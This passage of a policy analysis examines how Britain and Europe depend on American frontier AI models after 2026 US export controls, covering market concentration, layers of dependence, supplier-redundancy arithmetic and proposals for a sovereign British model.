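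Politicians outside government were blunter, with some European lawmakers describing the American power as a "kill switch". AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands among those who called for AI sovereignty. The three agree on very little else, so the idea has broad appeal, but they may mean different things by it. France's Conseil de l'IA et du numérique noted a growing number of conflicting ideas of digital sovereignty. It argued that the American government's version, in which the state asserts control over its companies' models, had come to resemble China's.

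According to The Decoder, some European researchers wanted massive joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Each proposal may be right for a different kind of dependence.

### How concentrated the market is

Most figures on dependence come from organisations with something to gain. Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, put the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 88%, but left out companies that run open-weight models on their own machines.

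Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. If the three companies split their 88% equally, the least concentrated possibility, they would contribute 3 × 29.3², or about 2,580. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Foreign governments have more reason to worry that all 88% belongs to companies under American law.

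Speakers at an event on British computing said that Europe hosts only about 5% of the world's data centres and that the UK public sector "leans heavily" on American-owned technology, according to the University of Bristol. The university hosts Isambard-AI and would benefit from more public spending on computers. The number of data centres is also a poor measure of computing power, since one large site can hold more AI chips than a hundred small ones.

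Allas (2026), in *AI and sovereignty*, gives a reason to worry less. She cites a finding by the McKinsey Global Institute, part of a consultancy that advises large companies, that other countries could supply the goods in three quarters of concentrated trade. Allas would ask which parts and uses of AI are worth paying to control, which is a better question than whether a country is sovereign. But the McKinsey figure covers trade in general, and the market for the best models may fall in the remaining quarter. In December 2026 the strongest public models all came from American companies, and the best alternatives were Chinese.

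### Five kinds of dependence

A country that uses AI depends on the model, the cloud service that runs it, the chips in the data centre, people who know how to use the technology, and the laws that govern the suppliers. Reducing one of these dependencies often does nothing to reduce another.

| Layer | What could go wrong | What helps | What does not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A supplier withdraws it or changes it | A tested alternative, or stored open weights | A promise of access without a fallback |
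| Cloud | A provider suspends an account | Domestic hosting by a domestic operator | A second model on the same cloud |
| Chips | A government bans exports | Chips already installed, and a treaty on future supplies | A domestic model, which needs the same chips |
| Skills | Nobody knows how to switch systems | Permanent staff and regular practice | Buying another subscription |
| Legal jurisdiction | One order affects every supplier in a country | A supplier or stored model outside that country | More suppliers in the same country |

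Storing open weights is the cheapest protection against losing access to a model. A department needs to keep the files, the software to run them, and its own test results, so that it knows which tasks the stored model can take over. It must also reserve enough chips to run the model for all its users. Defence contractors such as Arondite are building software that makes it easier to swap models. Open models are not as good as the best closed ones, and a lag of a few months would matter to a cyber defender but not to an office that drafts letters.

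Those weights are of little use if the cloud service storing them suspends the customer. An American company has to obey American orders even at a data centre in Britain, so storing the weights in Britain does not by itself prevent this. Using a public computer such as Isambard-AI or a British cloud company is safer. Hosting a closed model in Britain gives less protection than it appears to, since its owner could still have to stop supporting or licensing it.

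A ban on chip exports would do harm more slowly, because the chips already in a data centre would keep working for years. Meanwhile, a government could ration them, negotiate, or look for another supplier. Britain has little prospect of making its own replacements. The Council for Science and Technology's *CST Advice on a Sovereign AI Chip Design Industry*, written by the government's scientific advisers, says the country is unlikely ever to catch the leaders with a broad approach. The council wants Britain to specialise in parts of the AI chip market, which it expects to grow by about 30% a year until 2030. Specialising could bring in money and some bargaining power, but British chip designers would probably still need factories in Taiwan to make their chips.

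Staff are easy to overlook when planning for an embargo because it doesn't apply to them. But if a department has never used its backup model, its staff will have to learn how on the day the main one is withdrawn. The department could send one request in 20 to the backup throughout the year, compare the two models' answers, and occasionally switch all requests to the backup for an afternoon.

### Why a second American supplier is not enough

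Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a supplier fails a customer for reasons of its own, and a 2% chance that its government cuts off all foreign customers. If c is the chance of a government order, p is the chance that one supplier fails by itself, and a customer has n suppliers in the same country, the chance of losing them all is

c + (1 − c)pⁿ

With one supplier, the risk is 6.9%. A second from the same country cuts it to 2.2%, but a third barely helps, because the risk cannot fall below the 2% chance of an order. If the second supplier is in a different country with the same risks, the chance of losing both is 6.9% of 6.9%, or about 0.5%, though it would be higher if the countries might act together. The percentages are invented, but the pattern does not depend on the exact figures. In late June 2026, a customer who kept OpenAI as a backup for Anthropic would have had to wait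 for the newest model from both.

Contracts cannot solve this problem, because a company cannot promise to disobey its own government. Governments should still ask companies to commit to giving notice, keeping an older version running and helping customers move. Only an agreement between governments can deal with an export control, and most trade agreements let a country set aside its obligations for reasons of national security.

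A standing exemption would be more useful to Britain than a general promise. In 2024 the United States exempted Britain and Australia from licences for many defence exports as part of the AUKUS defence partnership. Britain might be able to negotiate a similar exemption for frontier models, with a list of approved public bodies and an agreed notice period, if it did so outside an emergency. The White House's answer in June showed that Britain can expect little from a request made during one. The president could still withdraw the exemption, so Britain would also need a fallback model.

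*Locked in* (November 2026), from the centre-left think tank IPPR, doubts that Britain can gain enough bargaining power alone. It recommends that Britain manage its dependence on American models by working with other middle powers until together they become indispensable. The idea is sound, but the partners would first have to give each other access. techUK's *Protecting Sovereignty Through Partnership* (2026) warns that the EU's plans risk using nationality as a substitute for trust, and estimates that shutting the UK out could cost up to £22.34 billion over five years. That figure is a worst case, and techUK's members want to sell to Europe. Even so, techUK's complaint is the same one the European Commission made about Washington in June.

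### The Turing Institute's plan for a British model

In October the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the British government, urged it to write an AI sovereignty plan and warned that the country could otherwise end up as a "high-value AI customer" (Daws (2026), *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*). The same month George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, said Britain needed its own AI so that it would not depend on foreign systems that could be cut off (Stan (2026), *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*).

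In November the Turing Institute published a roadmap with two main proposals. Britain should build a medium-sized open-weight model by late 2027, and the sectors that would suffer most from a sudden loss of AI should have two suppliers. The institute has a stake in the first proposal, since a national model would probably bring it work.

The timetable looks achievable with existing computing capacity. Isambard-AI would need 11 days to supply the GPU-hours used to train Olmo 3.1, and 46 days for Apertus, if it did nothing else and its chips worked equally well. Trial runs would add to that time.

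It is harder to say who would use a medium-sized British model. It would have helped in June only if it could do the work of the model that was withdrawn. Like Apertus, it might be well behind the best American models when it is released. A bank that needs the best tool for finding flaws in its software would still want Mythos.

The cost of building one model is a weaker objection than the cost of the series of updates that would have to follow. Dependence on foreign chips would also remain.

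There are cheaper ways to get much of the benefit. The Tony Blair Institute opposes building a British ChatGPT and instead proposes a national laboratory to develop and build on open-source AI. Such a laboratory could have a useful model ready within months and replace it whenever a better one appeared. Cosine, a private company supported by the Sovereign AI programme, is training a coding model called Lumen Sovereign with advice from BT, Lloyds, NatWest and BAE Systems, among others. According to the University of Bristol, Cosine planned to deliver the model in late 2026, a year before the Turing Institute's target date.

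Training from scratch would still give Britain an experienced team and a model whose training data is known, which matters for police or intelligence work. Those are reasons to fund a modest project and judge it partly by the engineers it trains, but not to make hospitals use the model if an adapted foreign one works better.

The proposal for two suppliers is the stronger half of the roadmap, and it could start sooner. Regulators already expect banks to plan for the failure of important outside suppliers, so they could also ask banks to show that they can switch models within a set time. The rule should require at least one option that an American order could not remove, which for now could be an open-weight model running on a British computer. It need not cover tools that a bank could do without for three weeks, such as a writing assistant, but it should cover essential systems such as the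 one that blocks fraudulent payments.
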